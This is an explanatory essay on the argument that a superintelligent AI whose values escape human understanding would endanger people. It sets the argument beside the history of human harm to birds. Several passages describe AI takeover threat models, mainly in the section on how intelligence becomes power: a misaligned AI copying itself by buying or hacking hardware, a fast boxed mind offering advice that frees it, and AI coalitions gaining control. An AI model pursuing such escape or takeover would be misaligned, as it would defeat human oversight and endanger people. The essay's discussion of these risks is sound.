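# The argument that a greater intelligence is dangerous because its values may exceed and escape human understanding

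## What the argument says and where it comes from

Some researchers and philosophers who work on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that people would endanger themselves by building a mind far more intelligent than their own, even if it never malfunctioned and wished nobody harm. Such a mind might want things that its makers could neither understand nor change, and it would have the power to get them. The argument is about as old as computing. Its proponents usually compare this power to the power humans already have over other species, which have no idea what humans are doing with it.

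When a swallow nests under the eaves of a barn, the owner's choices can decide whether its chicks live. She may mend the roof in May or wait until September, sell the land for housing, spray the field where the swallow hunts insects, or leave the eaves open because a conservation scheme pays her to. The swallow sees the ladder and the van, but it has no concepts for the mortgage, the planning rules or the pleasure that some people take in having swallows about. Watching for longer wouldn't help it understand the owner's reasons, including those that happen to favour it.

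The argument puts future humans in the swallow's place. In steps, it runs:

1. People create an agent far more intelligent than themselves.
2. The agent's intelligence gives it power over them.
3. The agent's values diverge from their interests.
4. They cannot understand those values well enough to foresee the divergence or to correct it.

Therefore their welfare rests on aims that they neither grasp nor control.

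### The terms

The argument concerns a superintelligent agent, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best humans in practically every kind of thinking, so a chess program doesn't qualify. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts. He warns against picturing machines as climbing a single scale of intelligence towards the human level. A search engine, for example, has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. He expects that by the time machines are competent in every area, they will almost certainly be far ahead of people in many of them, so there will be no single moment when machines overtake people.

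An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it wants because they help it reach something else. The barn's owner may want her family to be comfortable for its own sake, and want scaffolding only for the sake of the roof. One reason to distinguish the two is that an agent's instrumental goals can harm you even when its final goals have nothing to do with you, as the scaffolding can destroy the swallow's nest. Value divergence is a difference between what one agent wants and what another wants or what is good for it. Alignment is the work of preventing value divergence in AI by making a system's goals and conduct fit what people want or what is good for them.

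Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others may want or do. A power asymmetry exists where one party can decide what happens to the other, but not vice versa. How much the premise about power asserts depends on the definition of intelligence. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On that definition, a vastly more intelligent agent is more powerful almost by definition, and the open question is whether anyone will build one. *AGI safety from first principles* (Richard Ngo, 2020) explains the same idea as doing well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. A reader of the report objected that the two are different, since a child can do well at pattern puzzles without caring about them or getting anything by them. If intelligence means doing well on cognitive tasks,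 the claim that it leads to power is empirical and could be false.

The fourth premise is that the less intelligent party cannot understand what the other is doing, why, or what it will do next. The more intelligent party does not have the same difficulty, since the barn's owner can learn a good deal about what swallows need.

The argument concludes that people would depend on the greater intelligence's aims, which is a more modest claim than people often take from it. Someone can depend on a stranger's aims and do well. The agent's power and our inability to understand it would be enough to create this dependence, even if the agent were kind. Divergent aims make the dependence dangerous, but the argument still needs a further step to get from divergent aims to actual injury.

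### A danger in the relation itself

People who make this argument often describe the danger as structural, meaning that it comes from the relationship between humans and the greater intelligence and would exist even without malice, malfunction or misuse. A tenant with no lease and a kind landlord is in a similar position. Nobody has wronged her, and she may live in the house for forty years, but her home depends on the landlord's plans and she has no way to hold him to them.

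Russell thinks that catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly. The machine can cause it while working perfectly, by pursuing the objective they gave it. He sees no need to suppose that the machine becomes conscious and invents its own purposes.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told an interviewer in June 2025 that AI brings two completely different kinds of risk, according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025). He said the first kind, people misusing AI, accounts for most of the risks and all of the short-term ones. The second comes from AI that gets very smart and decides it doesn't need people. He compared this to owning a tiger cub that is cuddly and a little bigger than a cat. The owner had better be sure that it will never want to kill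 him when it grows up, because if it ever did he would be dead in seconds. Even if the tiger never harms him, his safety depends on what it wants.

A structural danger guarantees that the weaker party is exposed to harm, but whether harm follows depends on what the stronger party values. This is why the argument includes a premise about values diverging. On the structural reading, fixing bugs and screening out malicious users would not reduce the danger. People would have to refrain from building the agent, limit its power, shape its values, or learn to understand it well enough to intervene.

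"Beyond human understanding" can mean two things, and arguments about AI often shift from one to the other. A greater mind's values may *exceed* human values by being higher or richer, as a person's concern for justice or music has no counterpart in a robin. Or they may *escape* human understanding, so that people cannot make sense of them. Either can be true without the other. Many people recognise a saint's values as higher than their own and understand them easily. Values can also be foreign without being any better, like those of the birds that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine in *Orthogonality*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, who care about having the correct number of stones in a nest. Conitzer has written the memoirs of ants who try to align humans with themselves, and these ants would face both problems, since human values would be higher than theirs and beyond their understanding.

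How people ought to respond depends on whether an agent's values exceed human ones or only escape human understanding. If they really exceed human values, the agent may have good reason to override human wishes, and people who resist may be opposing something good that they don't understand. If the values only escape understanding, people don't owe them that deference, but they face a practical problem because they can't predict what the agent will do or check whether it has gone wrong. The fourth premise requires only that the values escape understanding, so someone who thinks all talk of "higher" values is confused can still accept the argument.

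### From a docile machine to a second species

Alan Turing raised the worry in 1951, when AI barely existed. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes him as saying that a machine might think more intelligently than people do, and that even if people kept it subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would "as a species, feel greatly humbled". In a Manchester lecture that year, which Russell quotes, Turing said he expected machines to take control at some stage.

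The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, saw more clearly that the outcome would depend on the machines' aims. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) thought that machines able to design better machines would bring either utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the matter, and that it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings. In a more famous paper, which many writers date to 1965, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it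 was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

People who quote Good often leave out his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, as Gizmodo points out. They also leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good ties human survival to building the machine early, so he wasn't arguing against building it. But the condition is an odd one to rely on, because it makes human control depend on advice from the machine being controlled. The machine must already be docile to give that advice, and Good doesn't explain in his proviso how it would become so.

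In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes Good's passage and complains that Good did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. Vinge writes that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Good had asked how the machine's owners could keep control of it, but Vinge doubts that they would own it in any meaningful sense.

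Vinge also thinks that human extinction is one possible outcome and may not be the scariest. He tells readers to consider the different ways people relate to animals, and he imagines minds of roughly human ability serving as parts of larger minds, some of them doing only signal processing. He distinguishes weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind that is better in kind. He doubts that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach a single human insight in a thousand years of dog life. The comparison with birds concerns strong superhumanity, because more time to think would not help a swallow understand a mortgage.

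The sparrows in Nick Bostrom's *The unfinished fable of the sparrows*, which opens his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, choose whether to bring an owl into their lives, whereas Vinge's animals had no part in bringing humans about. Tired out by nest-building, the sparrows imagine how easy life would be with an owl to help build nests, look after the old and the young, give advice and watch for the neighbourhood cat. Pastus, the elder, proposes sending out scouts for an abandoned owlet or an egg. Only Scronkfinkle, a one-eyed sparrow with a fretful temperament, thinks they should first consider how to tame owls. Pastus answers that taming an owl sounds exceedingly difficult and that finding an egg will be difficult enough, so they should begin with the egg. The flock flies off. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming, which they find very hard, especially with no owl to practise on.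 The fable ends with them still at work, afraid that the others will return before they have succeeded.

Bostrom's sparrow fable is about taming the owl first, while Vinge's comparison with robins is about who is whose tool. The sparrows have two projects, getting an owl and controlling it, and the outcome depends on which they finish first. Pastus understandably puts off taming because it looks harder than finding an egg, and the sparrows who stay behind discover that it is.

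The fable illustrates the argument's first two premises but does little to illustrate the others, because the sparrows understand the threat. They know that owls eat sparrows, and the reader's dread comes from knowing it too.

In *How the gains we make in AI could ultimately destroy us*, the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris (2016) observes that people don't hate ants and sometimes take pains not to step on them, yet destroy them without a qualm when a building has to go up where they live. He worries that machines might treat people with similar disregard. The analogy illustrates indifference, which means giving another's welfare no weight, as distinct from wishing it harm. Harris also thinks that with a large enough gap in competence, the "slightest divergence" between the machines' goals and human ones could be fatal. The ant analogy doesn't really support this strong claim, because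 a builder's goals differ more than slightly from an ant's.

Harris expects such machines because of three assumptions, listed in *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016): intelligence is a product of information processing in physical systems, people will go on improving their machines, and humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. These assumptions support the premise that people will build a superintelligence, but none of them concerns values. The rest of the argument depends on Harris's analogy with ants.

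In a later interview, given when GPT-4 was the current model and transcribed by The Singju Post as *ChatGPT Could Be The Start Of The End!*, Harris went further. He says there is something "inherently dangerous for the dumber party" in such a relationship, because being less intelligent means lacking insight into what the smarter party is doing, why, and what it will do next. He asks his host to imagine that dogs had invented humans to improve the lives of dogs. For about 10,000 years the invention has mostly worked out well. Dogs understand the leash and the word "walk", but nothing of what their owners do on the phone. Harris then supposes that a virus with 90 per cent mortality begins to jump from dogs to people. Owners who had made quite irrational sacrifices for their dogs would kill them all to save their children, and the dogs would never know why.

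Of all the animal stories, this one comes closest to the full argument. It has makers, a power asymmetry, a comprehension gap and real affection, and it still ends badly because the owners have something they value more. It is less clear that the story supports the word "inherently", since by Harris's own account most dogs have done well for most of that time, and only their exposure to harm is inherent. A mismatch in intelligence also doesn't always hide the stronger party's aims. A beginner playing a grandmaster can't predict the next move but knows that the grandmaster is trying to win.

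In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell named the "gorilla problem", which is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines of substantially greater intelligence. Gorillas are close relatives of humans, so the gap in intelligence is far narrower than the one between people and ants, yet the gorillas' future now depends on humans. Russell also treats this as an engineering problem. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2020), he complained that nobody had yet explained, even in outline, how "a less intelligent species, namely us" might keep more intelligent machines under control forever. His proposal is to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives.

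Ngo, whose report treats the gorilla problem as the same argument, gave it the name that has stuck. In his "second species" argument, AI systems become more capable than people at the tasks by which people maintain their control of the world, and if the systems don't want to obey, humanity may be left as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. He then dropped the animals and set out what he would have to show:

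- People will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans.
- The systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
- Those goals will be misaligned, meaning that they aim at outcomes undesirable by human standards and trade off against human goals.
- The development of such systems would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo claims only that there is a significant chance of all this without a concerted effort to prevent it. He treats agency as something that needs an argument, whereas the animal stories can assume it because owls obviously pursue goals. Understanding isn't on his list, so a second species argument works even if people understand the machines' goals perfectly well but lack the strength to resist them. Failing to understand those goals makes people's position worse because it removes the warning, and with it much of the chance to bargain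 or make repairs while they still have the upper hand.

### Who presses it now

The most prominent recent statements of the argument have come from people who helped build the technology. Paul Christiano is one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers and made today's chatbots possible. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On 9 November 2026 he opened that year's Hinton Lectures, a Toronto series that Hinton co-founded, by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. His definition of a takeover, included in the transcript in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), describes a power asymmetry. AI systems would be pursuing goals and would be in charge on Earth as humans are today, and anyone who wanted to stop them, even Donald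 Trump, would be as ineffective as a private person trying to stop the US military.

Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026) reports that Christiano called AI "a second species which vastly outnumbers and outsmarts humans". Hinton, introducing him, said the central difficulty is that being intelligent is different from wanting what people want. Christiano bases his case mainly on how recent AI agents behave and uses the species comparison as a description. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that he predicted in October that people would soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow, let alone understand, and would have to rely on AI to check AI.

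"High risk" is a judgement, and Christiano told the audience that he had no quantitative model behind it. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). A 15 per cent risk would be appalling in any other industry, though it is well short of "likely".

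### What an analogy can prove

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith opened his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024) with a one-premise version of the second species argument. The premise is that artificial general intelligences, AI systems with abilities as broad as a human's, would amount to another advanced species on the planet, and a stronger one than ours. He concludes only that this is scary. He admits that the argument is "very far from airtight logic", but he likes it as an intuition pump, a story that makes a conclusion vivid without proving it, and says he often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk.

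An analogy of this kind can show that something is possible. An anthill destroyed to build a car park shows that a powerful being can be dangerous without being hostile, and Harris's dogs give reason to doubt that the weaker party would see trouble coming. A good analogy also helps people see what to look for. Ants die on building sites because they occupy ground that the builders need, which raises the question of whether a superintelligence would need anything that people occupy.

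The analogy with ants carries an outcome from one case to another only if the feature that produced it carries over too, and facts about ants can't show whether it does. An analogy also can't yield a probability, especially from a single case. Humans are the only species with this kind of control over the others, and among other animals intelligence and dominance don't go together in any obvious way. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a survey of the argument and the replies to it, includes the remark that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any clear sense.

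Carlsmith himself names the biggest difference between the cases: "we get to build the aliens in question". That is reassuring only to the extent that makers can determine the values of what they make, and the animals' case provides no evidence on this because animals did not make humans. Other differences make the human position look worse. One is speed, since machines could have an advantage over humans that humans have never had over animals. Harris points out that electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no smarter than a team of good researchers could do 20,000 years of their work in a week.

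Much of the argument's persuasive force comes from the choice of animal. Hinton advises anyone who wants to know what life is like when you're not the apex intelligence to "ask a chicken". His interviewer thought at once of his own French bulldog, who has no idea where his owner goes in the morning and seems to have a pleasant life. Neither animal understands much of what people do, so the gap in intelligence can't explain why their lives differ. They differ because people want companionship from bulldogs and meat and eggs from chickens.

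## What human power has done to birds

Humans have probably driven about one in nine bird species to extinction, even though they want nothing in particular from most of the world's 11,000 or so species. In *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves*, Cooke, Sayol and colleagues (2023) estimated that 1,430 bird species have died out in the last 126,000 years or so, and that people probably contributed to almost all of these losses.

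Scientists know of only about 640 of the lost species from fossils or written records. To estimate the rest, Cooke and colleagues modelled how the number of extinct species in the fossil records of 69 island groups, all settled before 1500, depended on each group's environment and on how hard scientists had searched there. Then they calculated how many extinctions scientists would have found if they had searched everywhere as thoroughly as they have in New Zealand. The model gives a 95 per cent chance that the true total lies between 1,327 and 1,544, but that range depends on some cautious assumptions, such as that no undiscovered extinctions happened on continents, so the real number may well be higher. For the Pacific alone, Cooke and colleagues estimate 875 extinctions, while other researchers' estimates range from about 800 to more than 2,000.

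The worst wave of bird extinctions peaked around 1300, when people first settled Hawaii, the Marquesas and New Zealand. Species were disappearing about 80 times faster than the natural rate. The settlers were few and had no guns or bulldozers, but they had fire, and they brought pigs, dogs and rats to islands whose birds had never met anything like them.

### Deaths that nobody wanted

In the 1890s New Zealand built a lighthouse on Stephens Island to keep ships off the rocks. The island was the last home of Lyall's wren, a songbird that couldn't fly. Cats arrived with the settlement, and within a few years the wren was extinct, though nobody involved had wished it any harm.

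Cats are the largest direct human-related cause of bird deaths in the United States, and buildings are second. *Bird–building collisions in the United States* (Loss, Will and colleagues, 2014) combined 23 studies and estimated that between 365 million and 988 million birds a year die by flying into buildings, mostly into windows, with a middle estimate of 599 million. Cats kill roughly four times as many, or about 2.4 billion. Skyscrapers cause few of the collision deaths. Scott Loss, who calls the toll "death by a million nicks" in Science News' *Windows may kill up to 988 million birds a year*, blames the country's many small buildings.

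Even the upper figure for buildings may be too low, because it counts only birds that people found dead or fatally hurt. In *Rehabilitation outcomes of bird-building collision victims in the Northeastern United States*, Kornreich, Partridge and colleagues (2024) examined the records of more than 3,100 collision victims taken to wildlife rehabilitators. About 60 per cent of them died, according to the American Bird Conservancy (2024), which concludes that many birds that seem only stunned die later. That seems likely, though birds in care may be worse hurt than those that fly away, so their death rates may differ.

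The effect of all these deaths on a species is less clear. *Collision Mortality Has No Discernible Effect on Population Trends* (Arnold and Zink, 2011) analysed 243,103 collisions involving 188 species of North American landbirds. The most vulnerable species were more than 10,000 times as likely to collide as the least vulnerable, yet their populations did no worse. Windows can evidently kill hundreds of millions of birds a year without causing a species to decline, possibly because many of the victims would otherwise have died of hunger or cold.

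Pesticides harm birds more indirectly. From the 1940s farmers sprayed DDT to kill insects, and it passed up the food chain into eagles, falcons and pelicans. Their eggshells became so thin that they cracked when a parent sat on them. An eagle could not connect a broken egg with a farmer's wish to save a cotton crop, and people took about two decades to make the connection themselves. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972, and bald eagles recovered. Newer chemicals have raised similar worries. Popular Science describes an experiment in which sparrows that ate seeds coated with a common insecticide lost weight and delayed their migration.

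Some side effects now reach birds that live thousands of miles from the people responsible. The latest update of the Red List, the main international register of threatened species, moved the emperor penguin up to Endangered, according to Alsumaria's *هل يواجه كوكب الأرض انقراضا جماعيا جديدا؟*. The penguins breed on sea ice, which is melting partly because of emissions from drivers and factory owners, very few of whom have ever seen an emperor penguin in person.

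### Taking the land

Habitat loss is the main cause of declining bird populations. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List, completed its eighth assessment of all the world's birds in October 2025. IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) lists 1,256 of 11,185 species as threatened with extinction. It also reports that 61 per cent of species have shrinking populations, up from 44 per cent in 2016. It attributes the declines mainly to the spread and intensification of farming, along with logging. These figures count species, and a declining species may still have millions of members.

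North America has some of the best data on the number of individual birds lost. *Decline of the North American avifauna* (Sauer, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2019) combined several independent monitoring networks with estimates of population size and found a net loss of almost 3 billion birds since 1970, or 29 per cent. The count covered 529 species in the continental United States and Canada and included only breeding adults (All About Birds). A separate check using weather radar, which detects migrating birds, showed a comparable fall over a recent ten-year period.

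These totals don't show how much of the loss is due to farming, but European figures give a hint. *The rate of species extinction in declining or fragmented ecological communities* reports that farmland birds there fell by more than half in 27 years, while forest birds declined only modestly.

People have also destroyed about 3.4 million square kilometres of wetland in three centuries, a fifth of the total, and 45 per cent of the 1,843 migratory bird species are in decline. These figures come from a September 2026 report by BirdLife International, a partnership of conservation groups, as summarised in El Periódico's *Casi la mitad de las aves migratorias del mundo están en declive* (2026). Migratory birds are unusually exposed because they need a series of sites along their route, and the owner of any one site can make the route unusable. The slender-billed curlew lost peat bogs to drainage,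 lost coastal wetlands in its wintering grounds, and was shot by hunters. Birdwatchers last recorded one at a Moroccan lagoon in February 1995, according to Down To Earth's *Almost half of migratory bird species now in decline* (2026), and the IUCN declared the species extinct 30 years later.

Farmers who drain a bog know they are changing it, whereas a lighthouse keeper with a cat did not know what it would do to wrens. But the birds are incidental to what the farmers want, so habitat loss is a harm from indifference, like the deaths caused by windows and DDT.

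### Birds as food

People do want something from chickens, so there are a great many of them. About 22.7 billion are alive at any one time, according to *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere*, compared with about 1.5 billion red-billed queleas, an African weaver that is the most common wild bird. In 2009 Europe had 1.9 billion chickens and 1.6 billion birds from its 144 most numerous wild species combined. By weight, poultry make up well over half of all the birds on Earth.

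Humans have increased the chicken's numbers more than any other bird's, but a chicken raised for meat typically lives for about six weeks, often in a crowded shed. Farmers know more about what chickens eat, what temperature suits them and which diseases they catch than anyone knows about most wild birds. The industry uses that knowledge chiefly to produce cheap meat and eggs. So a weaker party isn't safe just because the stronger one understands its needs.

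Human use has reduced the numbers of birds that people catch in the wild and don't breed. New Zealand's first settlers hunted the moa, a group of large flightless birds, and all nine species died out. According to CIFOR-ICRAF's *Report finds substantial trade and take of migratory bird species for consumption* (2026), people still eat 157 of the 224 species that BirdLife assessed for the international treaty on migratory animals, and they eat the most threatened ones at the highest rates. Data are patchy, but one estimate, which bzh.life's *Перелітні птахи зникають по всьому світу* repeats, is that people illegally kill or trap 13 million to 43 million migratory birds a year in Europe, the Mediterranean, the Caucasus and the Arabian Peninsula.

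### Culling a healthy flock

In November 2026 an egg producer in Okeechobee County, Florida, had to kill about 1.4 million laying hens and 360,000 chicks after avian influenza reached its site. WUSF's *Okeechobee egg facility tests positive for bird flu* (2026) explains that the virku can destroy a flock within days and has no treatment, so the response is to kill the sick birds and any others that may have been exposed, even if they seem well. Something close to Harris's story, in which a virus might turn affectionate owners against their dogs, has been happening to hens for decades.

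Avian influenza led to the death or slaughter of more than 633 million poultry between 2005 and 2024, with a peak of 146 million in 2022, according to official figures collected by the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) in its *High Pathogenicity Avian Influenza (HPAI) Situation Report 83* (2026). A separate WOAH briefing (2026) puts losses at around 80 million for the season from October 2025 to May 2026. The totals don't separate birds that the virus killed from birds that people killed, and the monthly figures leave out preventive culling around outbreaks. Even the worst year's toll equals less than 1 per cent of the chickens alive at any one time, and ordinary slaughter kills far more.

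People cull flocks to save neighbouring ones, protect exports and keep the virus away from humans. In the United States, 75 people have caught it since February 2024, with at least three deaths. Vaccines for poultry exist, but worries about trade have held back their use, so whether a hen lives may depend partly on a distant country's import rules. Some of these reasons serve the interests of chickens generally, but the hens being killed couldn't tell a cull that protects other hens from one that only protects profits.

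### Rescue

In 1980 only five black robins were left in the world, all in New Zealand's Chatham Islands, and only one was a fertile female. Islanders and government wildlife officers began a recovery programme with a single breeding pair. There are now about 350 adults, and in September 2026 the species won the country's Bird of the Year competition with 25,610 votes, as Xinhua's *Endangered black robin wins 2026 Bird of the Year in New Zealand* (2026) reports. The robins owe their existence to people about as completely as chickens do. They have nearly filled the suitable habitat on their two islands, which people keep free of pests, and will need a third island to keep growing in number.

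Anyone who uses birds to argue that greater power leads to ruin has to account for the many cases in which people have helped them. The Rodrigues warbler went from Critically Endangered in 1996 to Least Concern after people restored its forest. North America's wetland birds have increased by 13 per cent since 1970, while most other groups shrank, helped by nearly $2 billion of public funding for wetlands since 1989. *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the Act has prevented roughly 291 extinctions among animals and plants since 1973. Laws against shooting migratory birds date from the early twentieth century in the United States and Canada.

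Bolam and colleagues asked experts which bird and mammal species would have disappeared without conservation, and concluded that recent extinction rates would have been 2.9 to 4.2 times higher. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions*, which describes their work, calls this almost certainly an underestimate because they counted only clear cases. That may be right, although the figure rests on expert opinion about what would have happened.

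Conservation looks much less successful when measured by the Red List Index, which tracks how whole groups of species move towards or away from extinction. *Measuring trends in extinction risk* reports that the index for birds fell by 0.49 per cent between 1988 and 2008, and would have fallen by 0.58 per cent without conservation. Both results can be true because people are quite good at saving a species that is down to its last few members once somebody has taken up its cause, but have done much less to stop ordinary species from becoming rare.

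Even the rarest birds do not always get help. *Inevitable fates?* identified 98 bird and 49 mammal species whose wild populations had been below 50 at some point after 1950. Of the 141 species it could analyse, 57 per cent received some conservation attention, and only 36 per cent received direct action such as captive breeding or removal of what was killing them.

### Indifference, use and intent

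How much of the harm came from indifference depends on what one counts, and the estimates above classify causes rather than motives. For species in decline today, indifference is the main motive, because farming and logging are the biggest threats and few people clear land in order to catch or kill birds. For past extinctions, indifference and use are hard to separate. Cooke and colleagues list land clearance, introduced animals and hunting as causes, and on many islands the same settlers brought all three when they arrived by canoe. If one counts individual birds under human control, use accounts for far more of the harm than indifference, since nothing that happens to wild birds approaches the scale of the poultry industry.

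People deliberately kill comparatively few birds for reasons other than food, and hardly any out of hatred. This fits the claim that a stronger party can be dangerous without malice. It fits less well with the usual image of the ant under the bulldozer, since the largest single group of birds suffers because people find them useful. Someone who takes the comparison seriously should worry that a greater intelligence might use people, as well as that it might harm them because they are in its way.

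Intelligence doesn't seem to have protected birds much. The extinct species in the study by Cooke and colleagues include a Hawaiian crow, a cockatoo from New Caledonia and a parakeet from the Seychelles, and crows and parrots are the birds best known for their intelligence. These few examples can't settle the matter, and a bird that can learn to eat new food probably copes better when people change its surroundings. But where a bird lived clearly mattered a great deal, since an island bird, however intelligent, might never have met a rat or a human hunter before. About 90 per cent of recorded extinctions happened on islands, although more than 80 per cent of bird species live on continents.

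The birds that did well near people mostly had habits that happened to suit human farms and buildings. There are about half a billion house sparrows and a quarter of a billion rock doves, the ancestors of the city pigeon. Sparrows eat spilt grain and nest in roofs, and to a pigeon a ledge on an office block is much like a cliff. Nobody planned this for the birds' benefit, and a farmer who buys a more efficient harvester or a builder who seals the eaves can end it without meaning to.

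Protection grew as people became richer and learned more about birds. No medieval settler could have known that an island's rail lived nowhere else, and few could have afforded to leave good land alone for its sake. Rare Bird Alert points out that many of the poorest countries have the most species and lack the money to enforce their reserves. But wealth and knowledge also increased the harm. DDT, factory farms and much more forest clearance came in the same century as endangered species laws.

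The extinction rate for birds has fallen slightly since 1939, but Cooke and colleagues warn against reading much into this. Conservation may explain part of the fall, but officials are slow to declare a species extinct, and many surviving species may already have too little habitat to last. They cite forecasts that another 226 to 738 bird species will disappear over the next few hundred years. That would bring the losses since before the last ice age to as many as one bird species in six. So far, people's efforts to protect birds have lagged well behind their power to harm them, which offers only limited comfort to anyone hoping that a more advanced mind would be kinder.

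### What birds can't tell us

Much of the harm humans have done to birds comes from eating them and competing with them for land. Human ancestors ate birds and eggs long before there were farms, and people want the same fertile valleys and coasts that birds use. An AI system would have no inherited taste for human flesh and no need of farmland, though it might want land or energy for other purposes. People's fondness for birds also has a history. The 105,000 people who voted in New Zealand's Bird of the Year competition could enjoy colour and song, and had been children or raised them. An AI system might lack both the appetite that led humans to harm birds and whatever made these voters care about them.

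Birds also had no part in making humans. They did not choose which apes would breed, test the apes' behaviour or reject the ones that stole eggs.

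## How an advantage in intelligence becomes an advantage in power

The settlers who wiped out the moa were probably no cleverer than people who had lived 50,000 years earlier. But they had canoes that could cross thousands of miles of open ocean, and dogs to hunt with when they landed. Human brains barely changed over that time while human power grew enormously, so the intelligence of individual people can't fully explain the moa's extinction.

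The argument's second premise is that superintelligence would give an agent power over people. Whether that is true depends on what allowed humans to gain power through intelligence, and on whether an AI system could have the same advantages.

### How clever apes came to dominate

Individual intelligence certainly helped humans gain power over other animals, since no crow would invent the bow however long it lived. But Harris, in a video for Big Think, also points to language, which let people cooperate, and to the simplest technology. He thinks these already made humans unstoppable when they were hairless apes with sticks and flint tools. He also thinks humans very likely wiped out the Neanderthals, who made tools too, so a rival may lose to humans without being as far behind them as a bird is.

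Language also let people keep what they had learned. *Limits to Learning*, an essay on an online forum, distinguishes this cultural evolution from the learning done by a single brain in its lifetime. A navigator bound for New Zealand relied on star paths and hull designs that many people had improved before he was born, and he could hardly have worked them all out alone.

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo traces human dominance to large-scale coordination and new technology. He thinks both also drove later shifts in power, such as the industrial revolution, when some groups pulled far ahead of others with the same kind of brain.

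Ngo warns against assuming that intelligence leads directly to power. Scientific knowledge makes a modern person far more capable than anyone in the Stone Age, but he very much doubts that one modern person, sent back with only that knowledge, could take over the Stone Age world. She could be in only one place at a time, couldn't travel or send messages quickly, and might die in an accident. She would also have almost no infrastructure to use. Even if she knew how a steam engine worked, she would have no iron to build one and couldn't speak to the people around her.

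An AI system would escape most of these limits because it is software. Training a model takes much more computing than running it, so anyone with enough computing to train one has enough to run many copies, and each copy starts with everything the original had learned. Ngo expects that a misaligned superintelligence with internet access could make thousands of duplicates of itself by buying or hacking the hardware. He says it then becomes misleading to think about a "single AGI", and the comparison with a second species fits better. Unlike the time traveller, who would have to build her own forge, the system would also arrive in a world that already runs on computers.

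Developers could keep a highly intelligent AI on secure hardware and let it take only a few approved actions. Ngo thinks this would be much safer but less likely in a competitive market. In 2020 he thought it more plausible that almost everyone would have an AI assistant on their phone.

He concludes only that if misaligned AI systems as a group are much better at coordination and invention than humans and aligned AI systems combined, they will probably develop more technology and use it to gather more resources, unless people constrain them tightly or they fail to work together. Because this compares two coalitions, it does little to show that one machine can outwit one person.

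### Faster minds and better minds

A machine could surpass people by thinking faster, which Vinge calls weak superhumanity, or by having a better kind of mind, which he calls strong superhumanity. He illustrates the difference with a sped-up dog. Speed multiplies what a mind can already do, so a dog that can't do algebra still couldn't do it at a higher speed. Vinge adds that if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up, "we might see something different". He thinks that most speculation about superintelligence assumes the weak kind, and that the strong kind is a better guide to what would follow.

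Vernor Vinge worries even about "weak superhumanity", meaning a humanlike mind that runs much faster. He compares it to a person locked in a house, with only a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He has little doubt that over a period of years, in the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. This timing seems too optimistic, because ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters, barely enough time to read the advice. The prisoner might have to wait centuries, but would also have almost two years to plan a reply for each minute a master spent thinking.

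A mind running a million times as fast as a person would do a million weeks of thinking in a week. That is about 19,000 years, which Harris rounds up to 20,000. In the Big Think video, Harris imagines ten of the smartest people working a billion times faster. Each time you stopped to think for one second, they would do a billion seconds of work, or almost 32 years.

These multipliers are much less certain than the arithmetic. The factor of a million comes from comparing electronic circuits with biochemical ones, but a computer may need many more steps than a brain to reach the same thought. Today's AI models write much faster than people do, but nowhere near a million times faster. Ngo imagines a more modest speedup in an interview with the AI researcher Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. If 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists, along with their computers,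 ran 1,000 times faster, they would do 500 years of work in six months. Ngo finds it "kind of wild" to think of science making anywhere near as much progress in years or decades as it has in the last 500 years.

### What speed does not supply

Ngo concedes that his scientists would find it much harder to engage with the outside world. The technology writer Kevin Kelly raises this difficulty as an objection in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He calls the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back "thinkism". He argues that no mind could work out how the human body functions just by reading and thinking about all the existing research, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Someone has to run experiments to get it, and those experiments have to wait for cells to grow.

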